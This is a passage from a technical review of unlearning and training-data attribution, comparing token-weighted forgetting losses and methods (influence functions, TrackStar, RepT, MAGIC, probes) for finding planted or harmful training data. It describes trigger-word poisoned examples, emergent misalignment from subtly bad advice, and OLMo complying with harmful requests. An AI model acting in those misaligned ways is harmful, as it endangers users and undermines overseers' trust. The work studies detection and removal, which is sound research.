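$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^{*}+\ell_F^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_F^{\min}\big],$$

where *R* is the total retain loss, $R^{*}$ is its lowest possible value, and $\ell_F^{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss. A model can perform perfectly well on the retain set while finding "Optometrist" unlikely in this sentence, so the conflict is small. No model can find "was" unlikely here and still write normal English, so the conflict is large. Yüce and colleagues prove that if the two groups separate cleanly, and the number of tokens to select is known, then optimising the weights and the model together selects exactly the right tokens. They acknowledge that natural language may only approximately allow such a clean separation.

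Computing $\kappa_i$ directly would require training a model for every token. The practical version, called ATWU, instead uses one small linear function to compute each token's weight from the model's activation at that token. Every weight starts at ½. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating the linear function, with a penalty that keeps the average weight near a chosen value.

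### What perfect labels gain

Yüce and colleagues also tested how much unlearning could gain from a perfect selection of words, which the other comparisons did not. They took the word labels from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* as ground truth and used them directly as weights. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the task was again to forget 10% of TOFU's authors.

They tried the labels with two forget losses, plain GA and saturated GA. Saturated GA multiplies a token's GA loss by $p^{\beta}$, where *p* is the token's current probability and β is a positive constant, so the update shrinks as the token becomes unlikely, much as it does in NPO.

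A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers. "Forgetting" is the percentage drop in this score on the forget set, using the worst result across several paraphrases of each question. "Damage" is the percentage drop in the average score on the retain set, and "net" is forgetting minus damage. All runs included training on the retain set.

| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net |
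|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | GA | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Learned | GA | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Ground truth | GA | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| All 1 | Saturated GA | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Learned | Saturated GA | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned | Saturated GA, modified | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Ground truth | Saturated GA | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

With plain GA, perfect labels for which words to unlearn add 14.7 points to the net score. Unlearning all the words but switching to the saturated loss adds slightly more, 16.7 points. The two changes together add 61.4 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because GA's updates don't shrink as unlearning proceeds, so even with perfect labels a developer has to unlearn gently to avoid damaging the model, and many of the facts survive.

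The weak loss also hides differences between selection methods. In the same comparison, GA scored 39.4 with entropy weights and 39.7 with the n-gram version of Selective Unlearning, about the same as with perfect labels. A test using only GA would therefore suggest that there is nothing to gain from a better way of finding the words.

How near the learned weights come to the ground truth also depends on the loss. They achieve 16% of the gain from perfect labels with plain GA and 38% with saturated GA. With the modified loss the figure is 82%, but more than half of that improvement over unweighted saturated GA comes from the modification. It puts the weight into the exponent as well, so that each token contributes

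$$z\,p^{\beta z}\log p.$$

The modification changes nothing for perfect labels, which are all 0 or 1, so 86.2 remains the upper limit. For a given weight and β, it strengthens the update for uncertain tokens, because a smaller exponent makes the push fade more slowly. This fits the results, where forgetting and damage both increased, but Yüce and colleagues describe the modification as softening the update.

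Each figure comes from a single run, and an earlier version of the code gave the full method a net score of 66.6 instead of 78.1, so gaps of a few points mean little. The 45-point gain from perfect labels under the saturated loss is far too large to be noise. It also contrasts with RESTOR, where targeting did little for NPO, another loss whose push fades. The two experiments measure different things, since RESTOR counted true answers that came back and TOFU's invented authors have no true answers to recover.

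On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full learned method scored 91.7, while saturated GA applied to all words scored 62.1. RMU, also applied to all words, scored 85.9 after Yüce and colleagues tuned it carefully. Selecting words worked less well in the smallest task, forgetting only two authors. In that task, the learned method scored 29.5 on the 1B model, while direct preference optimisation, which trains the model towards a substitute answer, scored 72.2 without selecting any words. Yüce and colleagues explain that such a small forget set gives the linear function too little to learn from.

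Another test used RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, with the model Phi-3-Mini. The model had learned facts about these people in pretraining, and the forget set consisted of paragraphs, which is closer to the problem a developer faces. The learned weights with the modified loss raised the net score from 51.9 to 58.7, a much smaller gain than on TOFU. With NPO, the weights raised it from 8.5 to 18.9, a clear improvement but still a poor result.

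### Does uncertainty mark the right words?

Koh et al. and Yüce et al. disagree about how well entropy identifies informative words. Both use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen informative token scores higher than a randomly chosen grammatical one. Guessing would score 0.5. Koh et al. report that entropy beats the next-best score, 0.66, by at least 0.06. Yüce et al. report 0.67 to 0.68 for entropy, about the same as marking nouns as informative, and 0.75 for their learned weights.

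Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues took their labels from *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When they instead had a model extract the key phrase from each answer, entropy's score fell to 0.58, though it still beat the other weighting schemes. "Informative" evidently has no agreed meaning, even for short answers about invented people.

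Both groups used the Montenegro sentence as an illustration. Koh and colleagues point out that entropy highlights "Wait" and "Opt", the first fragments of the two professions. Yüce and colleagues found that it also puts weight on "respectable", "both" and "had". These observations are compatible, because a model is uncertain wherever the sentence could have continued differently, whether with another profession or just another turn of phrase.

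Entropy can also miss informative tokens, because a model may predict a deeply memorised fact with high confidence, as Wu and Zhou note. Before unlearning, Koh and colleagues' 1B model gave the informative tokens an average probability of 0.957. Entropy could still rank them above the grammatical tokens, which the model predicted even more confidently. The gap might be smaller for a falsehood that a model has read thousands of times.

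Memorisation also causes problems for the learned weights. When Yüce and colleagues trained the linear function on a model that had memorised the answers, it failed to find the relevant words, but it succeeded on a model that had never seen the answers. In tests with the earlier version of the code, a function trained before unlearning and then frozen gave a net score of 26.1, compared with 71.6 for one taken from a completed unlearning run and reused from the start. So the method can't reliably locate the unwanted words in advance, but finds them as the model forgets.

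False data poses a further problem, because an informative word may be true. In "Nelson Mandela was born in the United States in 1918", both the country and the year are informative, but only the country is false, and entropy can't distinguish the two. Selective Unlearning might spare the year if the retain set also teaches it, since both assistant models would then predict it. Weights learned from retain conflict might spare it for the same reason. The experiments here cover invented biographies, news, public figures and hazardous knowledge, but not planted falsehoods that replace a true answer, so they can't show whether selecting words would improve recovery of that answer.

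### Can the fact still be recovered?

If most of a sentence is left untouched, the model could still recover the fact. It can still write that Montenegro's father "was an" and might then complete the sentence from some remaining trace. But unlearning the whole sentence trains the model against "Optometrist" in exactly the same context, and the only extra training is against words that don't state the profession.

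The results with paraphrased questions favour selection if the loss is good. The forgetting scores in the ground-truth comparison count the worst paraphrase, and under saturated GA they rose from 50.0 with all words to 90.2 with perfect labels. Exact-wording tests would have missed much of this improvement. One method in the same study selects nouns and uses a different forget loss. Its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.047, close to the learned method's 0.035, but its forgetting score under paraphrase was only 40.9, compared with 84.4 for the learned method. Wu and Zhou's low extraction scores are therefore less reassuring than they look. Koh and colleagues did not test paraphrased questions.

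The worst case also covers prompts that begin with question-and-answer pairs from the retain set. Yüce and colleagues call this in-context relearning, although it doesn't change the model's weights. Relearning usually means further training, which is a harder test. Wu and Zhou did not run that test, and they warn that unlearning only a few tokens may leave traces that someone could exploit through such training.

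Labels can also miss a second mention of the same fact. Another TOFU answer, about how Montenegro's parents influenced her writing, refers to her father's "meticulous nature as an optometrist". The labels that Koh and colleagues used mark "meticulous nature", which answers that question, but not "optometrist". If these labels were used as weights, unlearning would target the father's profession in one answer but not in the other.

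## How can the responsible documents be found?

Before selecting individual words, a developer has to find the documents that contain them. Some methods search the corpus for text that is harmful or false in itself. Others, called training data attribution methods, start from something the model does and estimate which training documents caused it.

### Reading the corpus

Keyword search takes the least compute of any way to search a corpus. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. This works well for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as the names of pathogens, but poorly for finding falsehoods. A search for "Mandela" and "born" returns every document about his birth, true or false. It also misses false statements about other people, even though these can lead a model to give a wrong answer, as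 in RESTOR.

Moderation classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and compared classifiers with attribution methods at finding them. Their measure, AUPRC, is roughly the precision of a ranking averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores less than 0.01. They repeated the test after adding safe examples in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses.

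| Method | AUPRC without refusals | AUPRC with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS), Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC), Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The refusals hardly affected WildGuard and Llama Guard, but the methods in the lower half of the table, which use the trained model's own activations or gradients, often flagged the refusals as unsafe. A refusal follows the same kind of request as a harmful answer and resembles it in style. A developer who unlearned everything these methods flagged would also unlearn some of the examples that teach a model to refuse.

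Classifiers have more trouble when the harm is less obvious. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 unsafe conversations from real users into about 41,700 harmless ones. Only 46 of the 100 conversations that the WildGuard classifier ranked highest were unsafe, though low precision is hard to avoid when harmful data is this rare. On another set, where the harm was more explicit, WildGuard's top 100 included 59 of about 65 unsafe examples.

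Classifiers also detect only the categories their makers chose, which don't include false birthplaces. Even within those categories, text that passes the screen can do harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice. The data's creators had already removed every answer that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. The models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

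A general language model acting as a judge can apply any criterion that fits in a prompt, so it isn't limited to fixed categories. But it can detect errors only in subjects its training covered, and it has to process every passage. At one passage per second, a single judge would need more than eleven years to process C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages.

Checking each claim against a trusted source reduces reliance on the judge's own knowledge, but the source may be incomplete. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested a model on facts from a database built from Wikipedia. The database gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian and placed Victoria Park in Australia, so the model's answers "actor" and "United Kingdom" were counted as wrong, although there is a Victoria Park in London. A screen built on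 this database would flag some true sentences as false. Matching claims to passages adds further errors. Chang and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a passage states a given fact, and a manual check found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

A developer can also search the corpus for the model's words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the open training data of the institute's OLMo models. This works well when a model repeats memorised text, but it misses paraphrases. A short answer such as "the United States" matches too many documents to be useful. A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

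### Tracing an answer back

One could determine whether a document affected the model's answer by deleting the document, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. Doing this for all *n* documents in a corpus would take *n* training runs. The influence function estimates how each deletion would change the answer, using a single trained model.

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$ over *n* examples. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L(\hat\theta)=0$. Removing example *z* subtracts $\frac{1}{n}\ell(z;\theta)$ from the loss, and the new minimum $\theta'$ satisfies

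$$\nabla L(\theta')-\tfrac{1}{n}\nabla \ell(z;\theta')=0.$$

If $\theta'$ is close to $\hat\theta$, then $\nabla L(\theta')$ is approximately $H(\theta'-\hat\theta)$. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in parameters gives

$$\theta'-\hat\theta\approx\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

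Any measure *f* of the model's behaviour then changes by its own gradient times this shift:

$$f(\theta')-f(\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Let *f* be the model's loss on "Nelson Mandela was born in the United States". A large positive value means that the model would assign this sentence a lower probability if *z* had been missing from its training, so *z* may be responsible for the false claim. Some behaviours can't be tested with a single sentence. For these, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) has the model generate several answers, uses a judge to score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and builds *f* from the scores.

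A cheaper method leaves out $H^{-1}$ and takes the plain dot product of the two gradients. This can change the ranking. Take a model with two parameters, where

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla f=(1,1),$$

and suppose that document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B the gradient (0, 1). The plain dot product is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. With the curvature included, and leaving out the common factor 1/*n*,

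$$A:\ 1\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2=0.5,\qquad B:\ 1\times\tfrac{1}{0.5}\times 1=2,$$

and B leads by four to one. The loss curves steeply along the first parameter, which means that the rest of the training data holds it firmly in place and removing A would barely move it. Little else holds the second parameter, so removing B moves it further, even though B's gradient is smaller.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training stopped at a minimum and that removing a document moves the model only slightly. Large language models rarely meet the first condition. To estimate the effect of removing many documents, researchers usually add up their separate scores, which can fail badly for repeated text. If sixty passages give the same false birthplace, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the model still learns it from the other fifty-nine. The sixty scores therefore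 add up to very little, even though removing all sixty passages would remove the falsehood. Delta-Influence and IF-Guide, which use attribution to guide unlearning and training, both build on influence functions, so they make the same assumptions.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with eight billion parameters, *H* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, simplifies *H* by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer. It then approximates each of these with two much smaller matrices. This works because the gradient that one token produces in a layer is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the gradient coming back from its output. EK-FAC estimates a matrix for each vector, combines the two, and uses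 the actual gradients to correct the scale along each direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million in total.

EK-FAC makes the curvature manageable, but the developer still needs a gradient for every training document. Each gradient is as large as the model, so storing them all is impractical, and recomputing them for each new question is slow. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on models with billions of parameters searched only a small part of the corpus, for fewer than 100 model outputs. Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC out of their 8B tests because it didn't scale to that size.

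Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, computes each passage's gradient once and stores a compressed version for all later questions. For a text *z*, the compressed gradient is

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

*V* holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the training software already tracks. Dividing by the square root of *V* stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. *P* is a random projection that reduces each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. *R* is a curvature estimate for the projected gradients. It includes gradients from the test questions, so wording common to all of them, such as "is located in the following country", counts for less. A passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its *G* and the *G* of the model's answer. Using the angle instead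 of the dot product keeps long passages from scoring higher just because their gradients tend to be larger.

TrackStar searched the whole pretraining corpus of an 8B-parameter model, which was 160 billion tokens of C4. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of the facts tested, at least one of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. The figure was only 1.5% for a version that used the dot product without *R*.

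### Influential passages often don't state the fact

BM25, which doesn't use the model, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts. Chang and colleagues then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by only 0.83. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised it by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most influences the model's answer.

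This test favours TrackStar, because one training step moves the model along the same gradient that TrackStar uses to rank passages. It also measures the effect of showing a finished model a passage once more, which may differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of pretraining. Still, the passages suggest how text that doesn't state a fact can affect an answer. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the question of where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about comics and the film character Happy Gilmore.

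For 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages stated the answer it gave, and many of those answers were correct in another sense, like "actor" for Ricky Gervais. Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common associations. If a developer used the top passages as a forget set, most of them would not state the error. A falsehood planted many times should be easier to trace than a guess, but even then, passages about other people may have caused an error without stating it.

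BM25's advantage depends on the question and the passage sharing words. To reduce this overlap, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25's top 50 then contained 31% of the relevant passages, while cosine similarity between gradients found 63%. Activation similarity also found 63%, with much less computation.

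### Comparing activations instead of gradients

A developer can rank training texts by activation similarity without computing gradients. The developer runs the model on each text, records its activations, and compares them with the activations for the unwanted answer. In a related approach, the developer trains a probe, a small classifier that detects a behaviour from activations, and uses it to score the training texts.

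*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes RepT, which adds a small amount of gradient information. For each training example, RepT joins two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how that activation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the unwanted answer. To choose the layer, it compares neighbouring layers on a few sample texts and takes the point where their activations differ most, or the last layer if no such point stands out.

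Li and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives precision among the top *k* results, where *k* is the number of planted examples, so precision equals recall. The ranges cover the three models.

| Planted examples | Share of the data | RepT | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 97–99% | 24–29% |
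| Answers changed by a trigger word | 250 of 5,000 | over 99% | 5–8% |
| Silver's symbol given as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 34–45% |

For the trigger word, the gradient-based methods did little better than the 5% expected by chance. RepT was also faster, taking 26 minutes on a fully fine-tuned 7B model, while LESS, which compares compressed gradients, took 140 hours. RepT can also score single tokens. In an example about silver, it picked out "Na" in the training text.

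These detection scores are excellent, but the task was easier than searching a pretraining corpus. Between 5% and 10% of the data was bad, and each test used only one kind of bad example. Li and colleagues also took their clean data from a general instruction set, with no refusals deliberately added, and refusals had caused errors with plain activation similarity. RepT might handle refusals better, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually begin with different words, and RepT takes its gradient from the first word of the response. But ordinary web pages have no prompt and response, so RepT would have to be changed to search them.

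### How well the scores predict retraining

Finding planted examples is one test of attribution. A stricter test is whether the scores predict what happens when someone trains the model without certain documents. Developers have long had to choose between saving compute and getting accurate scores. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues describe methods that need little compute but struggle with neural networks, and accurate ones that require training thousands of models.

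The documentation for EleutherAI's *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, gives a correlation of about 0.3 between the scores of fast methods such as EK-FAC and TrackStar and the results of retraining. The library's paper, by Quirke and colleagues, reports lower correlations. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. For each of 50 test texts, they added up the scores of the documents in each subset to predict how the retrained models would rank, then compared that ranking with the actual one.

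| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Final model, full gradients | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |

So 0.3 is a generous figure for EK-FAC and too high for TrackStar. Random variation between training runs can't explain the low values, since MAGIC predicted the same 400 models almost perfectly. But a method with a low correlation could still be useful for localisation, because the correlation depends on the scores of all documents. The method could rank the few most important documents correctly and get the rest in the wrong order.

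MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how a slightly different weight on each example would have changed the final model. According to the documentation, this takes as much computation as three to five training runs, compared with about one for the fast methods. It also requires intermediate model states that the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen don't release, so outsiders can use it only on their own fine-tuning runs.

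MAGIC may also become less accurate over long training. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), its correlation with retraining was between 0.57 and 0.99 on short stretches of training, where the plain gradient dot product reached at most 0.21. Over full runs, MAGIC's correlation fell to about 0.2, which could easily be chance with only 12 subsets to compare. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of roughly 50 to 150 over a thousand steps.

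Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on hazardous knowledge. They took a 7B model pretrained on data filtered to exclude such knowledge and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from WMDP's biology papers. They then scored every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Attribution can therefore locate the individual tokens that contribute to hazardous knowledge, at least when a developer controls the training run and has enough compute to trace it.

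### Repetition, distractors and dilution

A benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) shows which features of a corpus make attribution fail. Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model on invented facts, so the model could only have learned the answers from their documents. In one task, it learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact. They also added distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test question but about an unrelated function.

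TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC's recall fell less, from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods never exceeded 35%. Distractors lowered EK-FAC's recall further and reduced TRAK's almost to zero. RESTOR's false facts, which appeared about sixty times each, would be at the difficult end of this range.

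Yu and colleagues trace the failures to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them, so the other tokens drown out the evidence. The standard loss makes this worse. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the ordinary loss −log *p* is related to that of the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1−*p*)], by

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{ordinary}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

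The gradient of a token's log-probability is its log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. The same factor appears in gradient ascent. It gives little weight to the tokens that the model has learned best, which are likely to include those of a fact repeated in 50 documents.

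Yu and colleagues therefore make two changes. They compute the gradients from the log-odds, and they average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, such as the top ten. In a test with 50 documents per fact and with distractors, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 1%. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the dot product, with the other methods in between.

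Yu and colleagues checked the result on an existing set of real facts by removing the highest-ranked training documents and retraining the model. When they removed the largest number of documents, log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8 points to 40 for TRAK. For EK-FAC, both fixes together increased the drop from 30 points to 46. Averaging only the top tokens mattered much less here, changing the result by at most six points either way. The best number of tokens also differed between tasks, and a developer searching for unknown harmful documents has no known examples to tune it on.

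BM25 did well throughout the invented-fact tests because each function had a unique name. The benchmark therefore can't show that improved attribution finds documents that a word search would miss. It also covers only one-token answers.

Pan and colleagues found that dilution also affects the unwanted answer, since a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, which blur its gradient. Their method, DABUF, therefore starts from training examples. Llama Guard screens the training set for possibly unsafe examples, people check these by hand (fewer than 200 in each experiment), and DABUF ranks the whole set by gradient similarity to the confirmed ones. On the conversations with real users, 51 or 52 of DABUF's top 100 were unsafe, depending on the model, compared with 46 of WildGuard's. WildGuard did better on the more explicit examples. Some of DABUF's score may come from the confirmed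 examples, which are part of the set it searches. Models retrained on data filtered by DABUF complied with fewer harmful requests than those retrained on data filtered by any rival method, but the tests used only 20 or 30 requests.

DABUF's clearest advantage is on problems for which classifiers have no category. Pan and colleagues planted 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations. The model's biased answers were short, so they could be used directly as the starting point for the search. Between 61 and 67 of DABUF's top 100 results were planted examples. Its AUPRC was 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.09 for a search by general text similarity.

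### When the corpus is not public

Most developers who build on someone else's model can't search its pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues wanted to know what kind of pretraining text leads to emergent misalignment in four open models, none of which has a public training corpus. As a substitute, they used one million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics.

Vetter and colleagues first looked for internal features connected with the behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find those that were more active after fine-tuning on bad advice than on good advice. They then amplified promising features in well-behaved models to see whether this caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Finally,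 they ranked the million documents by how strongly each activated the features that passed this test.

The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion posts. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But when Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the retrieved documents and paired them with matching prompts, fine-tuning on them didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Evidently, both the content of the documents and the form in which they are presented matter.

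Vetter and colleagues note that their method identifies kinds of content but can't show that any particular document was in a model's training data or caused the features to form. A developer could still build a forget set from similar documents, which would be unlearning by topic, as with WMDP. This offers little help with a specific falsehood, because the similar documents may not contain it.

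## Does removing the documents found and retraining change the model?

An attribution score is a prediction of how a model would change if it were trained without a given document. The direct test is to retrain the model without the documents found and see whether the unwanted behaviour becomes less common.

The prediction can fail even when the score is computed correctly. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) that influence functions estimate the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Deleting a tenth of the corpus is a much bigger change.

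The effect of deleting a single example is very hard to measure, because training runs differ by chance even on the same data. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small to measure it for just 50 examples. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 others each without a different one of those examples, keeping the rest of the data in the same order. Yu and colleagues warn that random variation between runs makes such measurements a poor guide to whether a method finds the right documents.

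Researchers usually delete a large group of high-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random. They need this comparison because a model trained on less data tends to learn everything less well, including the unwanted behaviour.

### A test with planted bad advice

In a 2026 study for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Rosser and Lee first tested removal on data where they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete, then retrained on the remaining examples. A judge model scored 800 answers to questions that test for misalignment.

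| Examples deleted | Risky examples found | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Chosen by activations | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Chosen by a probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Chosen by a judge model | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| All risky examples | 100.0% | 0 | 0.00% |

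After random deletion, the mixture was still half risky, but misalignment fell by almost five points. Without this control, EK-FAC would seem to have lowered misalignment by 6.6 points, but its advantage over random deletion is 1.8 points, about what chance could produce with 800 answers.

EK-FAC also found more of the risky examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps the examples it missed were more harmful. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain some of the gap, since there is only one figure per method. If the difference is real, recall can be misleading because it counts every bad example equally.

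The judge scored almost perfectly because the task was easy. Half the data was bad, and risky financial advice looks quite different from general conversation. But the experiment shows that most of these methods can find data whose removal changes a model, so their later failures on other data are more informative.

### Mislabelled answers in a real training set

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B usually refuses harmful requests, but it sometimes complies when the request ends with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The behaviour appeared during a stage of training on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The model almost never complied before this stage, but afterwards it complied 7.63% of the time on 120 test prompts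 of this kind.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared two differences in activations. For a prompt *p* where the model used to give the answer $r_0$ and now gives $r_1$, and for a training pair *d* with accepted answer $r_d^+$ and rejected answer $r_d^-$, they computed

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the activation at one layer of the model before preference training, averaged over the tokens of an answer. The first vector describes how the behaviour changed, and the second describes the direction in which a training pair pushes the model. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the first vector over 150 prompts to make a single probe, then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity between $v_d$ and the probe. As a check, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations. This raised compliance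 from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with an added instruction and had little effect on those without one.

In most of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In an example from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's own account of the work, a user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the accepted answer provides it while the rejected one declines. Such pairs arose because the developers had another model grade answers from 20 language models and accept the one with the highest grade.

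Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one. They compared the probe with LESS, the gradient method, and with a judge model that rated how toxic each answer was. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.63% when the model was trained on the unchanged data.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
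|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe lowered the harmful rate by 63%, and switching them lowered it by 78%. Relative to the rates after removing or switching the same number of random pairs, the reductions were 57% and 67%. Switching random pairs also lowered the harmful rate considerably, probably because it undoes part of everything the model learned in that training stage. It lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 72.5% to 68.5%, about as much as switching the probe's choices did, while removal left the score intact.

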